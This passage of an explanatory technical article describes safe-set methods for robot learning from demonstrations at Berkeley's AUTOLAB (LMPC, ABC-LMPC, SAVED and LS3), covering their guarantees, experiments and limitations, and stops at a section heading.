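# Constraint-safe robot learning from demonstrations at Ken Goldberg's AUTOLAB

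## What a safe set is and what it guarantees

Constraint-safe robot learning from demonstrations is a branch of reinforcement learning (RL), in which machines learn by trying actions and observing the resulting reward or cost. The robot starts from demonstrations, which are recorded runs of a task, and then practises until it does the task faster. Throughout, it tries to keep its physical state within limits a person has set, such as staying clear of an obstacle. Roboticists call these limits constraints, and "safety" in this work means only satisfying them.

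A robot that learns purely by trial and error finds out that an action is bad by taking it, which can damage the arm or anything nearby. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets*, Thananjeyan (2022) gives this as the reason why most impressive RL results exist only in simulation. He lets the user decide what counts as unsafe, such as a broken object or an arm inside a stay-out zone, and generally treats any such event as a catastrophe that ends the run and requires a human to reset the scene. A robot that only copies its demonstrations avoids most of this danger, but it stays as slow and clumsy as the person who demonstrated the task.

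AUTOLAB, Ken Goldberg's robotics laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, developed three methods that aim to let robots improve without causing damage. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, May 2019) presented a method for robots that can measure their own state but must learn how they move. *ABC-LMPC* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) assumed the motion model was known and proved what the approach guarantees in that case. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, July 2021) presented a version that works from camera images. Students led all three projects, with Goldberg as senior author. *Scalable Supervision for Safe and Efficient Online Robot Learning* (Balakrishna, 2022) groups the three under reinforcement learning from suboptimal demonstrations. All three methods let the robot try something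 new only while it has a plan that leads back to a state from which it has already completed the task.

### What the user supplies

The methods suit repetitive tasks, and Thananjeyan and colleagues give assembly, suturing and surgical knot-tying as examples. They assume that every attempt starts from nearly the same state and aims for the same known goal set, which contains the states that count as finished. The user writes a function that checks whether a state satisfies the constraints, and provides a modest number of demonstrations that reach the goal without violating them. The demonstrations can be poor in every other respect, so they can come from imprecise remote control by a person or from a crude hand-tuned controller.

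The cost is sparse, with 1 for each time step outside the goal set and 0 inside it, so the total cost of a run is the time it takes. The user therefore does not have to design a detailed scoring function, which is difficult and can produce unintended behaviour. ABC-LMPC also needs a model of the robot's motion, and LS3 needs recorded examples of constraint violations.

### Planning a few steps ahead

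All three methods choose actions by model predictive control (MPC). At each time step, the controller uses a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, to find the best sequence of actions over a planning horizon of H steps. The robot executes only the first action, and then the controller plans again from the resulting state.

A short horizon keeps the computation manageable, but the controller ignores what happens beyond it. A racing car that plans only a little way ahead can enter a bend too fast for any steering to prevent a crash. Sparse costs make planning harder still, because every 15-step plan that falls short of the goal has a cost of exactly 15, so the planner cannot rank them. The usual remedy is a value function, which estimates the remaining cost from a given state. The planner adds the value of the plan's last state to the cost of the planned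 steps, so plans that make progress have a lower total cost.

The AUTOLAB group searches for the best action sequence with the cross-entropy method. In ABC-LMPC's navigation and arm-reaching tests, the planner draws 400 action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution and simulates each one on the dynamics model. It keeps the 40 best-scoring sequences, refits the distribution's mean and spread to them, and draws again, for five rounds in all. The search at each new time step starts from the previous step's solution.

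### The safe set

A value function alone does not stop the car from entering the bend too fast. What would stop it is a requirement that each plan end somewhere from which the task can still succeed. In principle one could compute all such states in advance, but for nonlinear systems this is numerically hard. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks*, found a way around the computation. If a run reached the goal without violating a constraint, then every state along it is a state from which success is possible, and the rest of the run is the proof. Their sampled safe set is the collection of all states recorded in successful runs so far. Each state x in it carries a value:

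Q(x) = the lowest cost that any recorded run paid from x to the goal.

Q is infinite outside the set. Learning Model Predictive Control (LMPC) is ordinary MPC with Q as its value function and the added constraint that the last state of each plan must lie in the sampled safe set. Earlier states in the plan may lie anywhere the user's constraints allow, which lets the method improve on previous runs. The method needs one successful run to start, however slow. For a racing car, Rosolia and Borrelli suggest a lap at very low speed.

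This example uses invented numbers. A demonstration takes 10 steps, through states 0 to 10, and state 10 is in the goal set. The planning horizon is 3. From state 0, the planner finds three actions that reach state 6, from which the demonstration needed 4 more steps. The plan costs 3 + 4 = 7, against 10 for repeating the demonstration. If the robot follows it, the run takes 7 steps, and the two intermediate states, which no earlier run had visited, join the safe set with values 6 and 5. State 0 now has a value of 7. On the next attempt, the planner can also aim for the two new states, so it can build on this shortcut to find others.

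Rosolia and Borrelli tried the method on a simulated car with limited acceleration that had to drive around an obstacle and stop at a fixed point in the least time. The first run, found by brute-force search, took 39 steps. The next five took 21, 18, 17, 16 and 16. A conventional solver, started from the last trajectory, found nothing better nearby.

### Why the robot cannot get stuck or get slower

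Rosolia and Borrelli prove by induction that a robot that starts with a valid plan will have one at every later step, provided the system has no noise and the controller knows its dynamics exactly. Without this guarantee, the extra constraint would be of little use.

1. At the start of a run a valid plan exists: copy the first H actions of an earlier successful run, which began from the same state.
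2. Suppose that at some later step the robot has a valid plan ending at a recorded state s. It executes the first action. Because the model is exact, it arrives precisely where the plan predicted.
3. The remaining H − 1 actions still lead to s without violating a constraint.
4. Some earlier run passed through s and went on to the goal, so its next action is on record. Append that action. It leads from s to the next state of the old run, which is also in the safe set.
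5. The result is an H-step plan that satisfies every constraint. By induction, a plan exists at every step of every run.

In the illustration, after the robot's first action, its two remaining planned actions take it to state 6. The demonstration's next action then takes it to state 7. The planner may well find a better plan, but these three actions are always available as a fallback.

The same shifted plan shows why the cost cannot rise. In the illustration it costs 2 for the remaining steps, 1 for the borrowed action and 3 for the value of state 7, a total of 6. That is the original 7 minus the step the robot has just taken. Write P(t) for the cost of the best plan at time t, including the value of its last state, and c(t) for the cost of the step the robot then takes. The planner never does worse than the shifted plan, so

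P(t + 1) ≤ P(t) − c(t).

Adding this up over a whole run shows that the run costs no more than P(0), the cost promised by the plan at the start. And P(0) is no more than the cost of the previous run, because copying that run was one of the options. Hence

cost of previous run ≥ P(0) ≥ cost of new run.

A safe set does not guarantee that the robot ends up with the fastest possible run. Rosolia and Borrelli prove optimality only for convex problems, under further conditions and assuming that the runs have converged. An obstacle usually makes the problem non-convex, and then one can hope at most for a run that no small change would improve.

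### ABC-LMPC: noise, new starts and new goals

Real robots do not end up exactly where the model predicts. With noise, one successful run no longer proves that its states are safe, since a different gust or slip might have sent the robot elsewhere. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2019) therefore enlarges the safe set to include the goal set and every state that the old controller could reach under any possible sequence of disturbances. This definition restores the guarantees for noisy systems, but only linear ones.

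ABC-LMPC, short for Adjustable Boundary Condition LMPC, extends the argument to noisy nonlinear systems under several assumptions. The dynamics and the noise distribution are known, and the noise is bounded. Every step outside the goal has at least some fixed positive cost. The robot can remain in the goal set whatever the noise. Any demonstrator must reliably reach the goal from every state in the initial safe set, at finite expected cost. The planner must solve its problem exactly, optimizing over feedback rules that respond to the noise as it arrives, with every possible outcome ending inside the safe set.

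Under these assumptions Thananjeyan and colleagues prove four results:

- **Feasibility.** A robot that starts in the controller's domain always has a valid plan, so it never violates a constraint. The domain is the set of states from which H steps suffice to return to the safe set under any noise.
- **Convergence in probability.** The chance that the robot is still outside the goal tends to zero over time. The expected total cost is finite and each step outside costs something, so the robot cannot keep a fixed chance of being outside forever.
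- **Non-increasing expected cost.** From a fixed start, the expected cost of a run does not rise from one iteration to the next.
- **A domain that does not shrink.** The safe sets accumulate, so a start that was once allowed stays allowed.

The proof uses the same shifting argument, but replaces the borrowed action with an earlier controller's feedback rule and costs with expected costs. Using expected costs makes the performance guarantee weaker than Rosolia and Borrelli's linear result, which bounds the worst case. Under ABC-LMPC, an unlucky run may take longer than the one before it, but the constraints still hold for every realisation of the noise.

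The "adjustable boundary conditions" are the start and the goal. To reach a distant new start, the controller picks a state in the safe set and plans a short excursion towards the desired start, provided it can return to the safe set under any noise. The next iteration begins from a state near the end of that excursion, so the controller's domain expands gradually. This requires a sensible measure of distance to the target, supplied by the user, and a route outward from the goal along which the robot can always get back. For a new goal, the controller searches for old runs that passed through it, keeps the part of each run up to that point, and builds a new safe set and value function from those parts.

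#### The simulations

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In the first, a point mass subject to drag and noise steers around a large obstacle from 50 units away. The demonstrations cost 42.58 on average, and the controller reduced this to about 20 after one iteration. In the second, a seven-joint arm in the plane reaches past a circular obstacle, and the cost fell from 37.77 to about 18. Neither system violated a constraint during learning. Both tasks had a 50-step limit, so the demonstrations used most of the available time and left much room for improvement.

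The tests of start-state expansion used target starts that the controller could not handle without it. Given 100 demonstrations from the original start, the controller still failed from the target start after 30 iterations. With expansion, it reached the target start within 20 iterations in both navigation tests and within 16 on the arm, again without a violation. The baseline for cost was SAVED, which received 100 demonstrations from the target start. The arm's final figure comes from the fuller table in Thananjeyan's dissertation.

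| Target start | ABC-LMPC, mean of five final runs | SAVED, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, (−70, 0) | 29.4 | 21 |
| Navigation, (−60, −20) | 22.4 | 23 |
| Arm, hand at (−1, 0) | 19.4 | 24 |

The ABC-LMPC paper describes these results as comparable, which is generous for the start at (−70, 0), since 29.4 is 40% more than 21. The comparison favors SAVED by setting its best run against an average, and SAVED also had demonstrations from the right place. But ABC-LMPC was given the dynamics, while SAVED had to learn them. The test does show that the ABC-LMPC controller can gradually extend its range to starts that no demonstration covered. Its cost rose from 23.0 at iteration 4 to 32.6 at iteration 16 as the start moved toward (−70, 0), but this does not contradict the theorem, which applies only when the start is fixed.

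The third task used no demonstrations. The safe set began as the goal set, the region around a pendulum's resting position, and the controller expanded its domain upward from there. Once the domain included the region around upright, the goal changed to upright. The pendulum reached the current goal in every iteration. The recorded cost fell from 36.0 at iteration 12 to 13.8 at iteration 15 and to zero at iteration 18. By iteration 18, however, the pendulum started 0.6 degrees from upright, already inside the goal, so the zero shows only that the controller could hold it there. This small experiment matters to the theory because the pendulum is the only one of the three systems whose motion is clearly nonlinear. The point mass has linear dynamics, and the arm's joint angles change by the commanded amount plus noise.

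### What the proofs lose in practice

The controller cannot be run exactly as the theorem describes, because computing every state that a nonlinear system might reach under every disturbance is intractable. In practice the safe set is again a collection of recorded states, and noise can carry the robot into the gaps between them. Rosolia and Borrelli tested this on a simple two-dimensional linear system. About 3.6% of states fell outside the sampled set with 100 recorded runs, and about 0.3% with 1,000. The decrease in cost that the improvement proof relies on failed about 10.1% of the time with 100 runs and 4.3% with 1,000. ABC-LMPC's experiments recorded five runs per iteration, but these percentages do not carry over directly, because ABC-LMPC also keeps the runs of earlier iterations and fills the gaps differently, by counting as safe any state within a set distance of a recorded one.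 This makes planning practical, but nothing proves that the task can be completed from the added states. Wilcox and colleagues say that continuous approximations of this kind come "at the expense of maintaining theoretical guarantees".

Learning the dynamics weakens the guarantees more seriously. Step 2 of the feasibility argument holds only if the robot arrives where the model predicted, and the noisy version holds only if the model covers everywhere the robot might arrive. A learned model can fail both conditions, and then the rest of the old plan may lead into an obstacle. Thananjeyan accepts that the guarantees no longer hold when the dynamics are unknown, and instead supports SAVED with experiments that suggest some of the same behaviour remains.

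The optimiser is another weak point, even with a perfect model. The proofs show that a valid plan exists, but the cross-entropy method has to find it among a few thousand random samples. Starting each search from the previous solution helps, since the shifted plan is then close by. The search also covers only fixed sequences of actions, whereas the theorem assumes feedback rules that can correct for noise along the way. Finally, the optimiser enforces the constraints through penalties of 1 million for a plan that ends outside the safe set and 100 million for a state that violates a constraint. If every sampled sequence incurs a penalty, the robot still acts, because the penalties only rank the sequences.

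## Learning from measured positions with SAVED

Engineers often lack an exact motion model for the robots that most need careful handling. The arms of the da Vinci surgical robot are expensive and delicate, and their cable drives make them respond imprecisely to commands. SAVED, the AUTOLAB group's method for such robots, learns the motion model from experience. Thananjeyan and colleagues published the journal version in February 2020, shortly before ABC-LMPC. Without the proofs, the evidence for SAVED comes from its experiments.

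### The training loop

1. Train a dynamics model and a value function on the demonstrations, and put the demonstrated states into the safe set.
2. Start a run. At every time step, plan H steps ahead, execute the first action and record the result.
3. If the run succeeded, add its states to the safe set. If it failed, leave the safe set as it was.
4. Retrain the dynamics model and the value function on the recorded steps, then start the next run.

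A run succeeds only if the robot reaches the goal set and stays there until the time limit. A constraint violation ends the run immediately. Failed runs still enter the training data because they provide evidence of how the robot moves.

The value function starts from the true remaining costs in the demonstrations. Temporal-difference learning then updates it by moving each state's estimate toward the cost of the next step plus the estimate for the state that followed. The resulting function describes how the current controller performs, whereas LMPC's Q function records the best run so far.

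States can also be removed from the safe set. In LMPC, a recorded success from a state is permanent proof that the task can be completed from there. With SAVED, the retrained networks may no longer be able to repeat an old run, so Thananjeyan describes dropping very old states. For one simulated task, the group kept 5,000 states.

### A dynamics model that measures its own ignorance

SAVED takes its dynamics model from PETS, the method introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018). PETS trains five neural networks to predict the next state, each on its own random resample of the data. Each network outputs a bell-shaped distribution whose spread represents randomness in the robot itself, such as a slipping cable. The five networks' predictions tend to differ more where data are scarce, so their disagreement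 indicates how much uncertainty comes from a lack of data. More data reduce this disagreement but cannot remove the robot's own randomness.

The planner evaluates a sequence of actions by simulating it, 20 times in PETS's standard setting. SAVED uses the variant in which each simulation keeps the same network throughout and draws each next state from that network's distribution. The robot's true dynamics do not change from step to step, so a network that predicts them incorrectly at one step will probably do so at later steps too. Its errors then accumulate along the plan, and switching networks at every step would partly hide this accumulation.

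On four simulated tasks, Chua and colleagues matched the final performance of PPO, a standard RL method, in fewer than 100 trials. Of the models they compared, ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on all but the simplest task. They also warn that a network's predicted spread can take arbitrary values for inputs far from its training data. This is a greater problem for SAVED, which relies on simulated outcomes to judge whether a plan is safe.

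### The planning problem

At time t, SAVED looks for the actions u(t), …, u(t+H−1) that minimize

E[ C(x(t), u(t)) + … + C(x(t+H−1), u(t+H−1)) + V(x(t+H)) ]

subject to two constraints:

ρ_α(x(t+H)) > δ

Pr( x(t), …, x(t+H) all lie in X ) ≥ β

The symbols have these meanings:

- x(t) is the robot's state at time t, u(t) is its action, and H is the planning horizon.
- C is the sparse cost, V is the learned value function, and E denotes the average over possible futures. The planner draws these futures from the five networks.
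- ρ_α is a density fitted to the states in the safe set. It is positive within a distance α of any stored state and zero elsewhere. The threshold δ is 0 in every experiment.
- X is the set of states that satisfy the user's constraints, Pr is probability under the learned model, and β is the probability that the user requires.

When δ is 0, the first constraint requires a plan to end within α of a state from which the robot has already succeeded. ABC-LMPC later adopted this rule. The second is a chance constraint, which allows a limited risk of violation because a robot with an uncertain model can seldom rule one out.

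The planner checks both by simulation. It discards a plan if more than a fraction 1 − β of the simulations violate a constraint, or if any simulation ends outside the enlarged safe set. The cross-entropy method then refines the remaining plans as before.

The following example of a planning step uses invented numbers. The planner simulates each of four candidate plans 20 times. With β = 0.8, it allows at most 4 violations per plan.

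| Plan | Simulations that hit the obstacle | Largest distance from an ending to its nearest stored state | Average predicted cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.5α | 14 | Dropped: more than 4 collisions |
| B | 3 | 1.4α | 15 | Dropped: one ending is too far away |
| C | 4 | 0.9α | 17 | Kept |
| D | 0 | 0.2α | 21 | Kept |

Plan C ranks above plan D because it has a lower cost, even though plan C hits the obstacle in a fifth of its simulations. Once a plan meets the chance constraint, being safer does not improve its rank.

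#### What β does not limit

The parameter β limits the risk of each plan under the learned model, but it does not cap violations over a run or a whole training period. If every step carried an independent 1% chance of a violation, a 10-step plan would have a risk of about 10%, which is within the limit for β = 0.8. A 50-step run would have a risk of about 40%.

Twenty simulations are also a coarse test. If they were independent, a plan with a 30% risk would pass about 24% of the time, and a planner that tries hundreds of candidates has many chances to find one that passes by luck. The simulations aren't independent, however, because they share networks. If the planner divides them evenly among five networks, each network is used for four simulations. A plan would still be acceptable at β = 0.8 if one network predicted a collision in all four of its simulations and the other networks predicted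 none.

Setting β to 1 removes this allowance, because a single simulated violation then rules out a plan. The real robot can still violate a constraint if all five networks are wrong in the same way.

### Choosing the settings

The user has to choose α, β and the demonstrations, and Thananjeyan and colleagues varied all three to see what goes wrong.

Every simulated trajectory must end within α of a stored state. If α is too small, the robot makes no progress, because the planner can reject even a plan that copies a demonstration when the predicted endings spread wider than α. If α is too large, the robot enters unsafe regions, because the planner accepts endings far from any recorded success.

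The right value of α also depends on the units of the state. In the navigation tests, α was 3 and the state combined position with velocity, so a robot at a recorded position would count as safe even if it were moving 2 units faster toward an obstacle than in the recording. Other experiments used values from 0.05 to 15, so a value chosen for one robot is little help in choosing one for another.

Lowering β lets the robot explore more freely but leads to more collisions. The group used β = 1 for the simulated obstacle courses and 0.8 on the surgical robot, where the constraint left much less room to move.

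On one navigation task, 20 demonstrations were enough for SAVED, and 10 sometimes worked. Most of the main experiments used 50 or 100. The route of the demonstrations matters more than their speed, because the safe set keeps each new run close to earlier ones. As a result, SAVED may never find a much shorter route elsewhere.

### Simulated tests

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared SAVED with methods that were current in 2018 and 2019, training each method three times on every task with the same demonstrations:

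- Behavior cloning imitates the demonstrations and does not practise.
- PETSfD is PETS with a dynamics model first trained on the demonstrations. It has the same chance-constraint check as SAVED and a longer planning horizon, but no safe set. PETSfD Dense also receives a hand-designed cost that rewards partial progress.
- SACfD and OEFD are model-free, which means that they learn which action to take without predicting the next state. They therefore have no way to check a plan for violations, and the group gave them a large penalty for each violation instead.
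- The last comparison is SAVED without its safe set, an ablation that tests whether the safe set is responsible for the results.

In the navigation tasks, a point mass like the one in ABC-LMPC's tests had to reach a small region around the origin. SAVED planned 15 steps ahead. The final column gives each model-free method's best cost in 10,000 training runs, averaged over the three trainings.

| Task | Demonstrations (average cost) | Best RL method in the first 100 runs | SACfD / OEFD after 10,000 runs |
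|---|---|---|---|
| Open space, start 100 units away | 50 (73.9) | PETSfD Dense | 23.7 / 23.8 |
| Obstacle across the direct route | 50 (67.9) | SAVED | 21 / 21.7 |
| Obstacle with a narrow channel | 50 (67.9) | PETSfD Dense | 17.3 / 19 |
| Obstacle around the goal, one narrow entrance | 100 (78.3) | SAVED | 23.7 / 40 |

SAVED never violated a constraint on any of these tasks, including about 900 runs on the three tasks with obstacles, where a collision was possible. The other sparse-cost methods mostly avoided violations too, but PETSfD, SACfD and OEFD made essentially no progress in their first 100 runs, and a robot that never gets near the goal can easily avoid violations. SAVED consistently reached the goal and improved while avoiding the obstacles, and its costs in the first 100 runs were comparable to those of the model-free methods after 10,000.

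PETSfD Dense did better on two tasks because its cost measured the straight-line distance to the goal. This cost is useful in open space, but a planner that only minimizes that distance can get stuck against an obstacle that blocks the direct route. SAVED had difficulty on the task with the narrow channel, which the group attributes to the limits SAVED places on how far the path can change from one run to the next.

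Without the safe set, SAVED could still complete the navigation tasks, but its success rate was much lower, especially around obstacles. This is the most direct evidence that the safe set adds to what the value function and the chance constraint provide.

The two simulated arm tasks had no safety constraints, so they test only how quickly the methods learn. In the first, a PR2 robot arm had to reach a fixed point, starting from 20 demonstrations with an average cost of 94.6. In the second, a Fetch robot had to pick up a block and move it to a target, starting from 100 demonstrations with an average cost of 34.4. SAVED learned faster and more steadily than every other method on both tasks. The model-free methods did better when given 10,000 runs. Their lowest costs on the first task were 9 for SACfD and 60 for OEFD, and both reached 6 on the second.

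The safe set made training more stable on the block task but did not help on the PR2 reaching task. Thananjeyan suggests that reaching was too easy. Another possibility is that the constraint ruled out very little, because α was 15 there, which is large for a state that includes joint angles and a target position.

For the block task, the group automated the gripper and had SAVED learn only the arm's movement. They did this because the planner samples actions from a distribution with a single peak, which is a poor way to represent the choice between opening and closing the gripper.

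### Tying surgical knots

The most demanding test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of the surgical robot. One arm wraps a thread around the second arm, which then moves down, grasps the loose end and pulls it through. The group wrote a controller for the whole maneuver and recorded 100 demonstrations, averaging about 34 steps each. They then used SAVED to try to speed up the first arm, while the second kept following its hand-written controller. The group expected a substantial gain only in the first arm's wrapping motion.

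The state contained the positions of the arms' tips and nothing about the thread. To preserve the movements that make a knot, the group required the arm to stay within a 1 cm tube around the demonstrated path and limited each commanded movement to 1 cm. "Safe" in this experiment therefore meant close to the demonstrations, and the constraint partly defined the task. SAVED planned 10 steps ahead with β = 0.8.

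SAVED succeeded in over 75% of its first 50 training runs, which took about an hour. It completed the task fairly consistently after only 15 runs, which is a practical amount of training for a physical robot. It was not safe throughout learning, however, because failures and occasional constraint violations continued. Thananjeyan and colleagues report that the comparison methods succeeded less than 5% of the time. SACfD violated the constraint in almost every run, while PETSfD rarely violated it but almost never completed the task.

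The comparison with PETSfD is weaker than it looks from these figures. PETSfD used β = 1, a stricter limit than SAVED's, in a task with very little room to move. It also planned only 20 steps ahead, while SAVED's final controller needed about 22 steps to reach the goal. Most or all of PETSfD's plans from the starting position therefore probably fell short of the goal and had the same cost, so it would have had no basis for choosing between them.

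After training, the robot tied a knot in all 20 trials. The cost, which counts time steps for the first arm, averaged 21.9, about 36% less than in the demonstrations, with a maximum of 25. The success record is encouraging but still statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The lower cost shows that the first arm's motion became more efficient, but not that the robot learned to tie knots by itself.

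### The shortcut in the figure 8

In a second task on the same robot, the arm had to trace a figure 8 and reach the end of the path. The planner failed at the crossing, where it left the intended route and took a shortcut to the goal.

This was a good plan by SAVED's rules. The two strands of an 8 cross at a single position, so a state that records only position does not distinguish the arm's first pass through the crossing from its second. The demonstrations had reached the goal from the states just beyond the crossing on the final strand, so those states were in the safe set and had low predicted costs. They also lay inside the permitted tube. The cost counted only steps to the goal, so skipping the loop lowered it.

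The group solved the problem by splitting the path into segments that do not cross themselves. Adding a measure of progress to the state might also work, since the two visits to the crossing would then count as different states. A stricter β would not have helped, because the shortcut violated no constraint. Anyone who uses SAVED to speed up a demonstration has to check whether the order of its movements matters and whether the robot passes through the same state twice.

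### Limits of the method

Thananjeyan and colleagues left convergence and safety guarantees for SAVED to future work, along with support for a wider range of starts and goals. ABC-LMPC soon relaxed the requirement for a fixed start and goal, but only for systems with known dynamics.

Planning is also slow, which makes high-frequency control difficult. The group proposed training a separate network to imitate the planner's decisions. Thananjeyan develops this idea later in the dissertation, where a learner imitates a planner that is itself improving and can then choose actions without planning.

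The distance rule is also difficult to apply to camera images. It works when the robot can behave similarly from states that are close together, which is plausible for a few measured positions and velocities. But two images can differ in thousands of pixels because the light has changed, or in only a few because the gripper has touched an obstacle.

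## Learning from camera images with LS3

SAVED's distance rule is difficult to apply to images. It also becomes slower to check as successes accumulate, because the planner has to compare each predicted state with the stored states.

In Latent Space Safe Sets (LS3), Wilcox and colleagues replaced the distance rule with a classifier, a neural network that outputs a score between 0 and 1 for whether a state belongs to the safe set. The network can learn which visual differences matter, and checking a state takes the same time regardless of how many runs have been recorded. LS3 suits tasks such as moving a cable, whose shape is hard to describe with a few measurements.

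### From an image to a plan

LS3 scales each camera image to 64 by 64 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 12,288 numbers. An encoder network compresses these to a code of 32 numbers, and the robot plans using only these codes. To train the encoder, LS3 pairs it with a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code, and penalizes the squared difference between the original and rebuilt images. Changing the length of the code made little difference.

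The training penalty treats all pixels alike, which is a drawback for safety because a narrow gap between a cable and an obstacle may count for less than a change in the background. Balakrishna later proposed learning codes that keep the information needed to choose actions and leave out irrelevant detail.

The encoder learns only from data collected in advance. LS3 trains five further models on its codes and updates them during practice, after every 10 runs in simulation and every 5 on the physical robot:

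- The dynamics model predicts the next code from the current code and action. Like SAVED's, it is an ensemble of probabilistic networks.
- The value function estimates the remaining cost.
- The goal classifier judges whether a code represents a finished task.
- The constraint classifier estimates the probability that a code represents a violation.
- The safe-set classifier scores how likely the robot is to complete the task from there.

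The planner needs classifiers to check for violations and success because it works with predicted codes, which may not correspond to any realistic image. The user can still check for both in the real scene.

At each time step, the planner simulates every candidate sequence of actions 20 times. It looks for the lowest predicted cost among plans that probably end in the safe set and that satisfy

Pr( z(t+i) violates a constraint ) ≤ δ_C for each i from 0 to H − 1,

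where z is the code and δ_C is 0.2 in all the main experiments. This limit applies to each predicted state separately, whereas SAVED's β covers the whole plan. In a 5-step plan, four future states fall under the limit. Each could violate a constraint in a different four of the 20 simulations, so a plan could satisfy the formula even if 16 simulations included a violation.

LS3 plans only 3 to 5 steps ahead, compared with 15 in SAVED's navigation tests. In the simulated tasks, it also starts each search with 1,000 random action sequences instead of the previous plan. The proofs for known dynamics rely on the previous plan as a fallback, but this search can fail to find that plan again.

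### How the safe-set classifier gets its labels

The simplest labels would be 1 for every state on a successful run and 0 for every other state. But a run can go well for 80 steps and then fail, and this rule would label all 80 states unsafe. LS3 corrects for this with a recursive label:

label of s(t) = max( 1 if s(t) lies on a successful run and 0 otherwise, γ × score of s(t+1) )

A state is probably safe if the robot moved from it to a safe state in one step. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the score passed back at each step. The score on the right-hand side comes from the classifier itself, so LS3 alternates between computing labels and retraining the classifier on them.

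Suppose γ is 0.9 and a failed run joined a successful path for a while before going wrong. If the state where it joined scores 1, the three states before it score 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, counting backward. A plan ending at the state that scores 0.729 does not meet a threshold of 0.8.

If no candidate plan meets the threshold, LS3 multiplies the threshold by 0.8 and restarts the search. The first cut lowers it to 0.64, so the state with a score of 0.729 passes. A second cut, to 0.512, admits states up to six steps before the join. The safe-set constraint is therefore soft, because the robot still acts when every region within reach has a poor score. The limit on constraint violations does not change.

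The published formula is confusing because it uses δ_S both for this threshold and for the permitted probability of ending outside the safe set. Taken literally, the formula implies that cutting the threshold from 0.8 to 0.64 would raise the required probability of ending inside the set from 0.2 to 0.36, so loosening one requirement would tighten the other.

The choice of γ also matters. Wilcox and colleagues used 0.9 for pushing and cable routing but 0.3 for navigation and arm reaching. With 0.3, a state one step before the join scores 0.3, which passes only after the threshold has been cut five times from 0.8.

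### The data the user must supply

| Task | Successful runs | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation (simulated) | 50 | 50 with violations |
| Arm reaching (simulated) | 50 | 50 with violations, 100 short random runs |
| Pushing blocks (simulated) | 500 | 300 random or with violations |
| Cable routing (physical) | 420 | 150 random |

SAVED's planner can apply the user's constraint check directly to predicted states, but LS3 has to learn what a violation looks like from examples. These are easy to collect in simulation. For navigation, a script placed the robot at a random point, moved it in a random direction for 15 steps and then drove it at the obstacle. On a physical robot, collecting such examples risks the damage that the method is supposed to prevent. Wilcox and colleagues suggest using earlier runs of other controllers or collecting violations under human supervision. Balakrishna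 lists gathering useful examples without causing unnecessary violations as an open problem.

For cable routing, the random runs began like a demonstration and switched to random actions partway through. Including the successful runs, LS3 had 570 recorded runs before it began to practise. That is far more than SAVED needed for knot-tying, although SAVED could measure the arms' positions directly.

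### Simulated tests

In the navigation task, a point has to get around a large central obstacle. In the reaching task, a two-joint arm must bring its hand to a target without entering a forbidden zone. Each observation in this task contains several successive images, because a single image does not show velocity. The hardest task is to push three blocks a set distance across a table without any of them falling off.

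Wilcox and colleagues compared LS3 with three model-free methods and with a version of LS3 that has no safe set. SACfD imitates the demonstrations before practising. SACfD with Recovery RL also switches to a separate recovery controller when the predicted risk is high. AWAC learns from all the recorded data before it practises. Each cell gives the success rate and then the violation rate over all training runs, averaged over 10 separate trainings.

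| Method | Navigation | Arm reaching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SACfD | 36.3% / 0.6% | 50.2% / 14.6% | 42.5% / 3.3% |
| SACfD with Recovery RL | 18.4% / 0.1% | 47.3% / 14.2% | 46.6% / 5.4% |
| AWAC | 31.2% / 10.4% | 25.5% / 39.8% | 0.6% / 13.8% |
| LS3 without safe set | 81.8% / 1.9% | 73.6% / 24.7% | 36.6% / 12.2% |
| LS3 | 98.8% / 0.5% | 87.0% / 10.2% | 64.8% / 10.7% |

LS3 succeeded most often on every task. These figures cover all of training, so they favor methods that work early. Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues acknowledge on the project's website, *Latent Space Safe Sets (LS3)*, that both versions of SACfD eventually match LS3's performance. LS3 gets there sooner and fails less often on the way.

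The safety results are weaker. LS3 had the lowest violation rate on the reaching task, but its lead over both SACfD versions is about as large as the statistical uncertainty. On pushing, it violated constraints about three times as often as SACfD. Over 500 training runs, a rate of 10.7% is about 54 violations.

According to the paper's text, LS3 also violated constraints more often than both SACfD versions on navigation, and the website likewise counts two tasks out of three. But in the table, plain SACfD had a violation rate of 0.6% against LS3's 0.5%, and only the version with Recovery RL had a lower rate than LS3.

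#### Does success explain the violations?

Wilcox and colleagues argue that LS3 has higher violation rates than SACfD because it completes the task more often and so spends more time near states where a violation can happen.

On the pushing task, LS3's success rate can explain only part of the difference in constraint violations. If violations rose in proportion to successes, LS3 would have a violation rate of about 5%, half of what it recorded. LS3 without the safe set provides stronger evidence, because it succeeded less often than SACfD but violated constraints almost four times as often. AWAC almost never succeeded and still had a violation rate of 13.8%, so failing at the task did not prevent violations. However, success is only a rough measure of time spent near danger, and a direct test would count how often each method brings a block close to the edge.

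Another likely cause is the planner, which both versions of LS3 share. It allows a 20% predicted risk at each step and relies on a learned classifier to estimate that risk. In the group's pushing tests, lower values of δ_C generally led to fewer violations, and removing the constraint check led to more.

### Routing a cable

The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit. The robot started out holding one end of a red cable and had to guide it to a green target within 50 steps, without the cable or the arm touching a blue obstacle. To plan this, the robot had to predict how the rest of the cable would bend. The demonstrations took a wide path over the obstacle, so the robot had plenty of room to improve on them.

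LS3 soon became faster than the demonstrations. It succeeded much more often than SACfD and SACfD with Recovery RL, neither of which learned the task, and it violated constraints less often than either. Because LS3 was better on both measures, this result doesn't have the ambiguity of the pushing test. But each method was trained only three times.

The group also simplified the vision problem by giving every method images in which the cable was already separated from the background, and by using a color check to detect when the cable had reached the target or hit the obstacle. The experiment shows that LS3 can handle a deforming object, but it does not show that LS3 can handle a cluttered scene or changing light.

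### Which parts of LS3 matter

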